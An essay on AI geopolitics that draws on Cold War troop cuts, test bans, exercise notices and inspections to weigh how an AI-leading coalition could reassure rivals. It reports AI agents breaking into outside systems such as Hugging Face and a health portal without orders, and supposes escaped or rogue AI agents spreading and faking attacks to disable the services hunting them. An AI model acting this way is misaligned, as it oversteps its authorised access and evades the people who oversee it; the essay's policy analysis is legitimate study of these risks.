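A government that expects rivals to doubt its promises can instead practice *one-sided restraint*, which means giving up a capability, or the option to use one, without waiting for a treaty. The government hopes its rival will respond but acts without a guarantee that it will. This would suit the coalition because arms treaties often take years to negotiate, and AI may change the balance of power sooner than that.

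In Patell and Guest's game, such sacrifices reveal little because an aggressive state has nothing to take until the end. Cold War governments, by contrast, gave up forces and options they could have used at once, and historians can read what the other side's leaders thought of these sacrifices.

| | What the state gave up | Effect on its ability to attack | Visibility and reversibility | How the other side's leaders read it |
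|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria, 1955** | Its occupation zone, in exchange for Austrian neutrality and a Western withdrawal | Small | Obvious to all; hard to reverse without an invasion | Western leaders suspected other motives |
| **Khrushchev, 1955–56** | 640,000 troops, then 1.2 million | Unclear, because outsiders did not know the starting total | Hard to count; reservists could return | As modernisation, or as economic necessity |
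| **Khrushchev, 1960** | Another 1.2 million troops | Large on land, but missiles made up for some of it | Partly visible; suspended in 1961 | As genuine, but not a reason to relax |
| **Kennedy, 1963** | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, while others abstained | Very small | Easy to detect; easy to reverse | As an opening; a treaty followed in eight weeks |
| **Gorbachev, 1988** | 500,000 troops and six forward tank divisions | Large, especially for a surprise attack | Open to foreign observers; slow to reverse | As sincere, though Washington hesitated for a year |

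### Khrushchev's cuts and the Austrian settlement

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied part of Austria. They agreed to leave in a treaty signed in Vienna on 15 May 1955. According to *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*, the new Soviet leadership had insisted in April 1955 that Austria become neutral. The settlement was therefore a bargain rather than pure one-sided restraint, but it required Soviet troops to leave land they held.

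An aggressive Soviet Union might have accepted the same bargain. *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955* describes Austria as too small and poor to be worth fighting over. A neutral Austria also separated NATO's forces in West Germany from those in Italy. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence* describes how the Kremlin presented Austria as a showcase of what other Western states might gain by declaring neutrality. A Western leader could reasonably have seen the withdrawal as an attempt to weaken NATO.

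Khrushchev's troop cuts did not reassure Washington, even though Western governments feared the size of the Soviet army above all. In August 1955 Moscow announced a cut of 640,000 troops, and in May 1956 a further 1.2 million. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a doctoral study of how American leaders read Soviet gestures, shows that the announcements failed because Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody in Washington could tell a real cut from an accounting correction. The Soviet Union later claimed to have had about 5.8 million troops in 1955, but its own archives give an authorised strength of 4.8 million.

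American leaders had other explanations for the Soviet troop cuts. President Eisenhower was shrinking his own army and relying more on nuclear weapons, and he thought the Soviets were copying him. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought the Soviet economy needed the manpower. Dulles added that trained men could pick up their weapons again, so an army of two and a half million might quickly become one of ten million. American intelligence expected the smaller army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield.

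Bowen judges that Washington was wrong and that Khrushchev sincerely wanted to reduce tension. But six months after the second announcement, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Khrushchev may not have wanted a general war and still have been ready to use force to keep what he held. A troop cut could not settle whether his wish to avoid general war or his readiness to use force mattered more to the West.

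In January 1960 Khrushchev announced another cut of 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers, which would have left about 2.4 million. This time American leaders understood him fairly well. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told his colleagues that Khrushchev seemed to rule out general war as a deliberate policy and to rely on missiles as a shield while communism competed with the West. But Washington offered nothing in return and turned its attention to the missiles. Khrushchev had encouraged this. Time's *Russia With Epaulets Off* reported his boast that the Soviet missile lead was so great that the country could safely disarm, although it had four operational intercontinental missiles at the time.

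The cut also proved reversible. Khrushchev suspended the reductions in July 1961, blaming a Western military buildup over Berlin, according to *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, a retelling of the period's news by Real Time 1960s.

The coalition could easily repeat both of Khrushchev's mistakes. It could shut a third of its data centres without ever having said how many it has, leaving a rival unable to tell what the closure means. Or it could shut old data centres while training a model that does far more with the remaining ones, in which case the rival would focus on the new model rather than the closures.

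### Kennedy and graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought that single gestures would usually fail because suspicious rivals explain them away. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a series of small steps instead. A state would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the rival to respond in its own way. It would continue for a while even without a response, take larger steps if the rival reciprocated, and resist if the rival tried to exploit it. Throughout, the state would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

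President Kennedy did something similar in a speech at American University in June 1963. He urged Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

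Kennedy gave up very little by suspending atmospheric tests, because the United States had completed a large series of them the year before and went on testing underground. An aggressive president could have made the same offer, so the suspension was poor evidence of American aims. But anyone with the right instruments could detect a breach from abroad, and the Soviet Union could match the suspension at little risk.

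Both governments also already had reasons to want an agreement when Kennedy spoke. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier and had been discussing a test ban for years. His speech may have helped them act on a shared interest without changing what either believed about the other's ambitions. The coalition and its rivals share an interest in stopping rogue AI, so Osgood's method might work there. For example, the coalition could announce that it will disclose one serious software flaw each month for six months, and invite its rivals to disclose some of their own.

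### Gorbachev's tank divisions

In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, went much further. In *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev (1988) announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 within two years, and would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. He said the cuts did not depend on the arms talks then under way in Vienna (extracts in Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988).

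The choice of units mattered more than the number of troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated that Gorbachev was withdrawing only about a tenth of the Soviet troops in those countries, but more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* estimated that the six divisions made up a third of the forces that would lead an attack. He also promised to remove units trained to land troops and to cross rivers under fire, which an army needs much more for invading a country than for defending one. Later that month, a Soviet spokesman said that foreign observers and journalists could watch the troops leave, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

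This is why scholars of costly signals, including Kydd and Charles Glaser, treat the speech as a turning point. Kydd expects a sacrifice to be informative when it gives up an option that an aggressive leader would have valued at the time. An aggressive Soviet leader would have wanted to keep those divisions where they were, so removing them met that condition. Western leaders had to infer Khrushchev's aims from an overall troop figure, but Gorbachev removed the particular forces they feared.

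Bowen explains the success differently. He argues that American leaders believed a Soviet signal when they saw the Soviet leader risking his own political position to send it, and dismissed it when they thought conditions at home had forced him to. In his account, they dismissed the 1956 signal because they saw a leader relieving an overburdened economy, but believed those of 1960 and 1988 because they saw leaders opposing their own generals.

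But such a risk can also weaken the signal, because a leader who endangers himself to prove his good intentions gives his rivals a reason to worry about who will replace him. Bowen finds that American officials believed Gorbachev was sincere but then worried that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his policies, which is an example of the type shift problem. Hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991.

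Others doubted his sincerity or the value of the cuts. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation noted that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits anyway and would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States. It also asked whether Gorbachev would disband combat units or construction brigades. Some members of the new Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to an introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. Officials in Italy, another US ally, complained that they would struggle to maintain defence spending if the public felt less threatened, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

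George H. W. Bush, then president-elect, said he needed a little time to review the issues. National Security Archive (2008) argues that his caution lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. In Bowen's account, Bush began to revise his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks, so the speech alone does not explain the change in his view.

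### Did weakness do the persuading?

A rival explanation of 1988 is that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union was running out of money. On this view, Gorbachev's aims hardly mattered. He cut his army because he could not afford it, and Western leaders could see that he could not afford a war or a new arms race either. Bowen quotes Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, as saying in 1987 that the Soviets needed more from the Americans than the Americans needed from them.

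Economic weakness can explain why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, but it explains less well why he removed tanks and assault units from the front line. A poor but aggressive state could have saved money by disbanding construction brigades in Siberia instead. However, a government desperate for Western credit and technology might choose whichever cuts impressed the West most. Still, weakness alone did not reassure American leaders. In 1956, Dulles believed the Soviet economy was buckling, and this made him discount the troop cut. Weakness probably helped in 1988 by making a change in Soviet intentions harder to reverse.

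Why Gorbachev succeeded matters a great deal to the coalition, because it expects to grow stronger. If he succeeded because his country was in decline, his example offers little help to a rising power. But if he succeeded because he gave up the right forces, the coalition can imitate him by giving up the capabilities that frighten its rivals most, such as its disabling service's access to foreign computers. The evidence favours a mixture of the two, so the coalition should expect less trust than Gorbachev received for a comparable sacrifice.

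It would also have more trouble proving the sacrifice. Foreign journalists could watch tanks leave Hungary by train, but outsiders can't observe whether a government has given up its ability to break into networks. Some recent proposals therefore focus on chips and power supplies, which outsiders can count or switch off.

### Escrow

Escrow is a reducible cost, a deposit that a third party returns only if the owner keeps its word. Patell and Guest point out that if the coalition knows it will get its deposit back in 2035, it can behave until then and attack the day after.

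They propose depositing something that the owner can keep using indefinitely. The coalition could house a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network to train models or run its patching service. If the coalition attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit long after the coalition reached an agreed level of AI capability. This would only postpone the danger, but rivals could use the delay to catch up or negotiate.

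The size of the deposit is harder to settle. Like any forfeit, it has to match the value of domination, and few legislatures would send so much abroad. Chips also age quickly, which worsens the power shift problem, because a fixed deposit would lose value just as the temptation to dominate grew. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. Requiring the coalition to keep, say, 40 per cent of its computing capacity abroad would avoid some of the problem, but rivals would then need to know its total capacity.

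A powerful coalition might also take back its deposit of chips by force. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that domination is worth 50 to an aggressive coalition. If it has an even chance of recovering the chips, it expects to lose only half of them by attacking, so the deposit must be worth at least 100 to deter it. If its chance of recovery is 90 per cent, the deposit must be worth at least 500. In general, the deposit must be worth at least V<sub>D</sub> / (1 − r), where V<sub>D</sub> is the value of domination and r is the chance of recovery, both of which advanced AI would probably raise.

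The host can lower r by preparing to destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack. The coalition would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But a host with that power could also threaten the coalition's hospitals and banks, if they relied on the chips for protection. It might also invent a violation to justify seizing the chips for its own use. The ideal host would be strong enough to resist the coalition and have no use for a vast supply of computing power, but it is hard to name such a country.

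### Automatic degradation

*Automatic degradation* would remove the need for a host. The coalition's own systems would lock or destroy some of its key assets if they detected that it had launched a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. They add that a non-automatic version may already exist, because foreign intruders such as Volt Typhoon have penetrated American infrastructure.

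They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the UN resolution that endorsed it, any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Restoring sanctions required no new agreement, but a government still had to judge that a breach had occurred. A switch that reacts within minutes would leave that judgement to sensors and software.

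The designers would have to choose how much to lock and for how long. A month-long lock would limit the harm from a mistake, but would do little to deter a state that expects to win within the month. Permanent destruction would be a stronger deterrent, but far more dangerous if triggered by mistake. The coalition might also train new AI systems outside the mechanism. The expense would discourage this somewhat, and the mechanism could in principle treat building them as a violation too, but rivals would still have to find them.

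False triggers would harm even a perfectly peaceful coalition. Suppose the mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each year, and the coalition would lose 50 units if it fired. Over 20 years the chance of a mistake is about 18 per cent, so the expected loss is about 9 units. If the coalition would lose 20 units in a preventive war, the mechanism is worth having only if it lowers the chance of that war by more than 45 percentage points. A larger penalty therefore requires a more reliable trigger.

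Enemies would also try to trigger the degradation mechanism by faking an attack, whereas fooling an active shield would require hiding one, perhaps by jamming its sensors. Patell and Guest think that forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming, but that deceiving radar or seismic sensors with a false event may be easier than concealing a real one. A terrorist group or rogue AI could have as much reason to try as a rival government, because triggering the mechanism might disable the services hunting it. Letting officials cancel false alarms would help, but an aggressive government would use that power to cancel a true alarm.

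Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such schemes today, and they don't claim that it should. Escrow looks more practical than automatic degradation, which requires everyone to trust a detector that nobody has built. With escrow, the coalition could start with a small deposit, and rivals could see the chips arrive.

### The training pauses of 2026

AI developers have recently shown a different kind of restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated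 Press.

A foreign government can learn little about American intentions from these pauses. The companies stopped because they feared losing control of their own systems, and a state seeking domination would fear that too, since it could not dominate anyone with AI that disobeyed it. Peaceful and aggressive developers would therefore both pause. The companies could also resume whenever they chose, and foreign governments could not independently check what had stopped. The companies did not speak for the state either, and in late September President Trump said the United States would not be putting on the brakes.

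The pauses do show that developers take the danger of rogue AI seriously enough to delay valuable work. This could make a rival more willing to believe their warnings of an escaped agent, or to discuss a joint pause. But the incidents that led to the pauses showed that American AI agents could break into outside computers without orders, which may worry a rival more than the pauses reassure it. A pause would reveal more about intent if it covered work that an aggressive government would particularly want to continue, such as training models to attack foreign networks, and if outsiders could confirm that the work had stopped.

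## Advance notice and crisis channels

A state can tell its rivals in advance when an exercise will begin or where a test missile will land. It gives up less this way than by scrapping weapons, because it keeps its forces. Diplomats group such notices with hotlines and observer visits as *confidence-building measures*, which are agreed practices that make military activity easier to interpret without necessarily reducing forces.

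Advance notice is useful because routine military activity can look like the start of a war. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, and in August they invaded it. If states announce their exercises, their neighbours can worry less about those and concentrate on unannounced activity.

Suppose the coalition tests its disabling service 20 times a year, and each test looks from abroad like the start of a cyberattack. The rival puts the chance of a real attack this year at 2 per cent. Without notices, only about one such event in a thousand would be an attack, and the rival could not tell which. If the coalition announces its tests but forgets one in 200, the rival should expect an unannounced test only once in ten years, so the chance that an unannounced event is an attack rises to about 17 per cent. The lack of a notice would then serve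 as a warning, but a clerk who forgot to send one could cause a crisis, and this danger grows as the coalition's record improves.

An attacker might also announce its attack as a test. Notices therefore need to cover only specific machines at specific hours, so that any other activity stands out.

Even perfect notices would reveal little about long-term intent, because a state planning to dominate its rivals could announce every test honestly until it attacked. In February 1999, India and Pakistan agreed at Lahore to warn each other of missile tests, while Pakistani officers were already moving troops into position near Kargil, where the two countries fought that summer.

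### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, included the first Europe-wide arrangement for announcing military exercises. Compliance was voluntary. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 set much stricter rules that were politically binding on the same 35 states.

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exercises that required notice** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
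| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days, and an entry in a yearly calendar |
| **Observers** | At the host's discretion | From all signatories, for exercises of 17,000 troops or more |
| **Inspection** | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |
| **Soviet territory covered** | A strip 250 km deep along the frontier | Everything west of the Urals |

Under the Helsinki rules, both blocs announced most of their large exercises, though Eastern governments invited observers less often than Western governments did. The arrangement worked worst when it was most needed, as in September 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's communist government. The Soviet Union held a huge exercise, Zapad-81, near the Polish border that month. Moscow gave notice but did not state how many troops would take part. The Reagan administration called this a violation,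 but neighbouring countries had no right to inspect the exercise.

The Stockholm Document gave governments the right to inspect one another's military activities. The host could not refuse a request for inspection and had to answer it within 24 hours. It had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request and let them stay for 48 hours, but it could keep them out of sensitive installations. In August 1987, American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk that involved about 16,000 troops, just below the level at which Moscow would have had to invite observers. Governments in both blocs carried out more than a dozen inspections in the first two years, and Western officials generally judged Soviet compliance to be good.

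The Stockholm rules also barred governments from holding an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless they had told the others more than a year ahead. This made it harder to assemble an invasion force under cover of a suddenly announced exercise. But the 42-day rule did not apply to exercises that tested readiness by calling out troops without warning. Governments had to announce those only when they began.

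Russia later exploited such gaps in the successor agreement, the Vienna Document. It declared 12,700 troops for an exercise in 2017, just under the 13,000 that would have required it to invite observers, and several Western governments thought the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the forces on its border. Russia did not answer within the permitted 48 hours. Its silence served as a warning, as the system's designers had intended, but did not stop Russia from invading later that month.

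### Hotlines, ships and missiles

Advance notice only covers planned events, so governments also need a way to talk quickly when there are accidents and surprises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. It proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the area.

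But a government can lie over a hotline. When President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. In fact, Soviet forces had killed that government's leader. A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

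In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed one another at close range, sometimes colliding or pointing their guns at each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. It also required each navy to give three to five days' notice of activities that endangered shipping or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

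Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement largely held in October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war. But the agreement did not settle disputes about where ships had the right to sail, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters in the Black Sea claimed by the Soviet Union.

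The Able Archer exercise of November 1983 revealed a gap in the Helsinki system. NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders responded by putting some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general, decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response. The exercise mostly involved headquarters and messages rather than divisions, so a rule based on troop numbers did not address what made it frightening.

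Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. There is better evidence for the aircraft alert than for panic in the Kremlin, and the alert is enough to show that a small exercise can cause alarm if it resembles the last steps before a nuclear strike.

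In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches, the events that most resembled a nuclear strike. Each had to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch from land or submarine, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in Washington and Moscow that they had agreed to set up in 1987.

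Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people who watch for attacks. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights after notifying the Russian foreign ministry. The message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

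In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a joint early-warning centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches around the clock. It never opened. Officials argued about taxes and liability for construction accidents, while the two governments fell out over American missile defence. Neither government withdrew over the plan's purpose, but neither wanted the centre enough to settle the details.

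### Do such measures lower tension?

Supporters of confidence-building measures believe this history shows how enemies can build trust. They think each honoured notice shows a little goodwill, and that the habit may lead to larger agreements. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued that advocates had oversold these measures. In her view, they tend to follow an improvement in political relations, and governments that are still hostile either reject them or fail to carry them out.

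The Stockholm Document supports her argument. Negotiators had been meeting since January 1984, but the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection only in August 1986, after Gorbachev had taken power and begun to change its foreign policy. The Moscow centre also supports her argument, because it failed as relations worsened.

The hotline and the naval agreement fit her argument less well. Fear of another Cuban crisis produced the hotline. Relations were improving when the navies signed their agreement, but the navies kept using it through the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. Both measures dealt with accidents, and even a state that plans to start a war has reason to avoid starting one by accident. Neither measure required a government to open its territory or reveal its plans.

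The coalition might be able to agree with its rival on warnings about escaped AI agents while relations are still poor. It should expect much more resistance to notices about its strongest models, and it should not treat the rival's agreement to a hotline as a sign of trust.

### Notices for an AI system

The Stockholm rules worked partly because governments could see tank divisions from satellites and would notice an unannounced one. AI is harder to watch. A rival may detect a large training run because it uses a lot of electricity, but satellites can't show the rival an operator giving a running model a new instruction. Notices will therefore reassure a rival most about events that leave traces in the rival's own networks.

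The coalition might begin with four kinds of event. The periods below are only starting points for negotiation.

| Event | When the coalition gives notice | What the notice contains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large training run** | In a yearly calendar, then 42 days before | Scale, purpose and expected finish | When the coalition will become stronger |
| **Deployment of a service** | 30 days before | Networks it will enter and what it may do there | Which networks remain unprotected |
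| **Live test of the disabling service** | 14 days before, and again 24 hours before | Hours, target machines and a way to recognise the tool | Methods that a rival or a rogue agent could study |
| **Loss of control** | Within an hour of discovery, then regular updates | How to recognise and block the agent | A flaw in the coalition's own systems |

Training runs present the worst trade-off. Six weeks' notice might calm a rival that was merely uncertain, but a desperate rival that feared a decisive strategic advantage would learn roughly when the coalition expected to gain it, and so how long it had left to sabotage the data centres. The coalition could reduce the danger by announcing a run's scale and purpose but not its location, and by keeping the notices routine so that none of them singled out the decisive run.

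It would also be hard to decide which training runs are large enough to require notice. The coalition could set a threshold in computing operations, much as the Stockholm rules counted troops and tanks, but algorithms improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The coalition could also stay under the threshold by splitting one run into several smaller ones. The Able Archer exercise suggests adding a trigger based on what a model can do. If a model turns out to be very good at breaking into networks, the coalition should announce it however little computing it used.

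Tests of the disabling service are easier to handle. The tool could carry a digital signature that the rival's engineers can check to distinguish the announced test from an attack within minutes. The coalition should also run the tests on its own machines, or on machines whose owners have agreed, because a test on a rival army's machines would be an intrusion even if it were announced.

A real emergency leaves no time for a 24-hour notice. The coalition could ask for an exemption like the one the Stockholm rules gave sudden exercises, and tell the rival when the disabling service starts. But then the most threatening act would need no advance notice. It would be safer to send the rival the means to recognise the rogue agent and let the rival remove it from its own computers. This would be slower, and the agent might spread in the meantime, but the rival would not have to trust the coalition's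 promises about foreign software entering its networks.

A state could also abuse warnings about lost control by attacking deliberately and then claiming that its agent had escaped. To make that excuse less useful, the agreement could require any state that sends such a warning to help stop the agent by cutting off the agent's accounts and computing power and handing over whatever is needed to find every copy. A peaceful coalition would lose little by doing this, but an attacker would have to give up the access it had just gained.

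Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other country. He expected the channel between them to need dedicated technical staff. The coalition's members would also have to agree on which of them speaks for all, or the rival might receive contradictory accounts of the same escape.

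Two fellows at the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, suggested where to set the thresholds. Kyle Chan told VOA that governments would probably concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A threshold based on harm would keep trivial alerts off the line. But unauthorised access, which Triolo named as one likely trigger, should count too, because a government would want to know that an agent had entered a hospital's systems before it did any damage.

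### The American–Chinese channel of 2026

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign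 ministry continued to write "AI".

The break-in at Hugging Face had shown the need for crisis channels, and OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He thought it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

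In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary did not list the exchange on testing.

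Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

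Trump's remarks did not settle the matter. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation.

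If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But nobody has explained what human involvement means. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone must confirm each strike. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now, either side could make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Even if both sides kept the promise, it would address only part of a rival's fear, because a human can order an AI system to attack.

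The dialogue may also involve the wrong people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* described an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, as a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue and also run the trade talks. Their direct access to their presidents would help in a crisis, but an alert about a spreading agent needs to reach engineers on both sides within minutes.

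The two militaries already have a better model. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, their officers met in Shanghai to review the past year's encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. An AI channel could include regular reviews like those held by these officers and by the Cold War navies. Engineers from both countries could go through the year's alerts and false alarms and change any thresholds that had failed.

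The next session on AI was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government seems to have published a result by early December. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and on 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that American measures, including these limits, departed from what the two leaders had agreed, as UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險* reported. Because the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over chips could interrupt them. The governments could protect the incident channel by giving it its own staff and a rule that it stays open whatever happens to the talks.

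## Inspection by rivals and third parties

A government that receives a notice still has to trust the sender. Inspection lets the government check the notice, but what its inspectors learn may also help it attack the sender. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency–security trade-off* and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their account, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The chance that monitoring will expose cheating must be high enough that the monitored state would rather comply. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and the two states keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

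The first requirement can be written as an inequality. In each period, a state that cheats has a probability λ of completing its new weapons, which everyone then notices. If it fails to complete them, monitoring still exposes the attempt with probability τ. Once exposed, the state loses a reward for compliance worth at most S. The attempt costs k, and having the weapons is worth G more to the state than being caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, an agreement can hold if

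[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, all invented values, monitoring has to expose at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If G rises to 110, it has to expose all of them. AI that was expected to give a decisive strategic advantage would make G very large, so rivals would probably demand intrusive inspections. The reward S would also rise if the agreement averted a war, which would make the demand less extreme.

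Iraq shows how the second requirement can make inspections fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein kept United Nations inspectors out of his palaces and away from his Special Security Office. That office concealed his weapons programmes, but it also protected his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Washington concluded from his obstruction that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect himself, and that the resulting doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

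This matters for the coalition because people easily take a refusal as an admission of guilt. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI strategy, suggests that a state signals potential hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. Iraq is a strong reason to be cautious about that inference. The coalition or a rival may refuse the other's inspectors only because it fears what information they would take home.

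### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph those establishments from the air. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, promised to study the idea. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev rejected it. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), he said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only confirm the fragmentary information that each side's intelligence services already had.

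A week later, Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had also called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Khrushchev wanted Eisenhower to accept a Soviet plan from May, under which inspectors would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack. Eisenhower offered to accept it if Moscow accepted his.

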